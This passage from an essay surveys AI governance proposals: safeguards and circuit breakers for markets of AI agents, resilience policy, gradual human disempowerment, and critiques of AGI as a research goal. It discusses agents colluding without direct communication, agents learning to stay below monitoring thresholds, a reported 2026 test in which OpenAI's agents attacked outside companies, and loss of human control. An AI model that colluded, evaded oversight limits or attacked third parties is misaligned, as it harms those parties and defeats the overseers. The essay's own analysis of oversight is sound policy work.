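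A patchwork like this might have no clear moment of arrival. Its abilities could grow slowly as agents acquired new skills, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better way to divide the work. A law that applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations could miss it, since every model in the group might fall below that threshold. It would also be unclear who had to notify the regulator.

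Tomašev and colleagues would have overseers track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete but their members can't complete alone, and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also have overseers look for small groups that keep working closely together, which could be turning into what they call "intelligence cores". People couldn't do this unaided. Ten thousand agents can form almost 50 million pairs, so even a supervisor who read every agent's work would not know what the agents were doing together.

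The large agent teams of 2026 fit this picture only in part. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Together they worked for 880,000 hours, or about a century, so a test of one agent's time horizon would have been a poor guide to what the team could do. But the agents all belonged to OpenAI and used one of its internal models. They were more like the staff of a firm than traders in a market, and OpenAI could test the whole team and switch it off. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but nobody has a comparable way to stop agents that belong to thousands of different owners.

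Groups can also behave worse than tests of their members suggest. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by monitoring the market, without communicating directly. An evaluator who tested one of these algorithms alone would have found no collusion.

Some of the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose would work as fast as the agents do, so they address the worry about speed better than most of the other alternatives. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and a market of AI agents could do the same. If transactions suddenly multiplied, or one group began taking over the computing power, the system would first slow down the agents involved or charge them more for each action. If that failed, it would pause everything inessential until people understood the problem.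 Some of the limits would be secret, because capable agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Each agent would also have an identity tied to a legal owner and would put up a deposit before taking on risky work.

All of this assumes that somebody runs the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that emerge, and sealed ones from those open to the rest of the economy. By default we would get an open one that nobody designed, where agents take part in ordinary commerce and no operator can halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues admit that adoption could outpace the safeguards if connecting agents becomes very easy, and that many of their measures still need research. They also worry that safer agents will be slower and more expensive, and lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge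 more. This might work if customers bear the cost of accidents, but they will have little reason to pay extra if other people bear it.

### Preparing to absorb the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread slowly through the economy, want policy to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to cope with harm when it occurs. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in a few trusted hands and which they consider brittle because a single leak or capable open model can defeat it. They want governments to collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers, fund research into risks, and strengthen existing defences against hackers and disease.

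An official who took this approach would spend less time measuring models and more time checking how prepared hospitals and banks are for attacks. Suppose attackers can use AI to turn a published software fix into a working attack within a day. A hospital that installs updates once a month could be exposed for about 29 days after a fix is published, while one that installs them within two days would be exposed for at most one. The official could set a target for how quickly hospitals install updates and check whether they meet it without knowing anything about the newest model. The official might also check how long an emergency department could treat patients with its computers switched off.

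Resilience takes time to build. A health service may need years to replace old equipment, while in the middle case of the automated research model described earlier, software became a thousand times better in about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will move so fast, but their case for resilience also rests on how much experts disagree about the future. Faster updates and better disease surveillance would be worth having under almost any forecast.

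That is a good reason to start building resilience now, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. A society can recover from a week without banking, but it might not recover from a pathogen that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, and it could not recover from permanently losing control of very capable AI. Somebody still has to restrict the models to guard against dangers of that kind.

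### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow progress in AI shouldn't reassure people, because they could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI's abilities never jumped and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people at all. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly because they can't work without people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms therefore need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose some of the influence that comes from being needed. Their deliberate influence may weaken too, because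 a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' labour.

Taxes show how this could happen without a crisis. Suppose labour earns 60% of national income and is taxed at 30%, while capital earns 40% and is taxed at 20%. The government then collects 26% of national income, 18 points of it from labour, so workers supply more than two-thirds of the revenue. If AI cut labour's share to 10%, the government would still collect 21% of national income, but workers would supply only a seventh of it. The budget would look fairly healthy, but the government would mostly have stopped depending on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to respond less to what their people want.

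Each step would be reasonable. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals. Trying to fix the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. If a government shared out the profits of AI, people would have an income, but they would depend on the state for it when the state had little need of them.

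Pensioners are a counterexample, though only a mildly reassuring one. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions, which shows that votes can protect people whose labour the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among younger workers who pay taxes and expect to draw pensions themselves one day. There has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

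Because there would be no single event to wait for, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each part of society.

| Part of society | What a government could track |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income; how many major company decisions AI makes; how much money it spends unsupervised |
| Culture | How much popular material AI produces; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are |
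| State | How complicated new laws are; AI's part in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic pressure still changes results |

If the indicators worsened, governments could require that humans make critical decisions, limit what AI may own, and tax its earnings to support human work. Kulveit and colleagues consider such limits mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without limits may grow richer than those with them. In the worst case, people would have the least power in the most powerful economies. This is still a race, but it has no end point, and a country that gets ahead may be worse off.

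*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. It makes the same criticism of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms from AI to build up until some shock causes a collapse. The assumption needs defending, because companies can build better AI only while chip factories, power grids and investors keep functioning, and a society in serious trouble might not keep them functioning. But the objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's account, in which institutions visibly break down, than against one in which the economy grows and governments run smoothly while people lose influence.

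Fast progress makes the indicators go out of date quickly. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual report on human influence would describe a world with much weaker AI than the current one. Kulveit and colleagues argue successfully against the view that everything will be fine as long as there is no sudden jump, but they never suggested that fast progress would be safer. They are less helpful on what to do, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

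### More than one goal

The other alternatives still ask where AI is heading. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, ask who chose the destination. They list six traps, which existed before the current interest in AGI but which they think it makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume they want the same thing.
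- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion:** the people who will live with the results, and experts from other fields, have no say in the goals.

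Several of these have already appeared in the history of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion definition, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss, turned a goal for humanity into a target for investors. The same researchers also doubted that tests such as ARC's would help, because developers would optimize for the scores. The special harnesses that OpenAI and Nvidia used on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this concern was justified.

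They recommend that researchers state goals specifically, pursue many of them by many routes, and include more people in choosing them. A government could do the same. A health minister might fund AI to shorten the wait for cancer scans, ask patients and radiographers what usually causes the delays, and then measure the wait. A science ministry could divide public computing power among several approaches instead of giving most of it to the largest models. Each of the five contests that Kahl and Mitre describe between America and China would also need its own goal.

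Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. They accept that this might avoid some of the traps, but they object that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word has associations that encourage hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better goal, but people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle such disagreements through democratic deliberation, which can make decisions more legitimate but rarely speeds them up.

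Others object more strongly to the effect on policy. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, regards AGI as a myth that distracts governments from the technology they have to regulate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote his description of it as "an emperor with no clothes". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve everything, almost any harm or expense on the way to it seems justified. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use on the grounds that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway.

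The institute thinks this helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does. This also changes who counts as an expert. Nurses know a lot about what goes wrong on a ward, but people who predict that AGI will transform all work treat nurses only as people it will happen to. The institute also blames those who warn of extinction, because they make AI seem all-powerful and so encourage governments to race for it. It cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative as a precedent. The administration spent $1 billion on it in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet its own goals.

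Part of this argument has aged badly. The institute wrote that talk of AGI masked the "shallowness" of the models of the time, and it relied on a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. A system that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem or break into a well-defended browser is hard to call shallow. But the complaint about priorities doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a minister can neglect hospitals for a distant goal whether or not that goal is achievable.

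Attention to AGI sometimes takes attention away from other things, as when politicians use the race to argue against rules for existing products. But the same worries about very capable AI helped produce California's SB 53, which makes developers report incidents with the models they already have. And a government that dismissed all talk of future AI as a distraction would have been badly prepared for 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test.

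In a footnote, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that strong consensus on goals may be crucial when people have to act together, as in the climate crisis. An international agreement to slow AI research would be another such case. Countries could pursue different goals for AI separately, but they would still need to agree on which research to stop.
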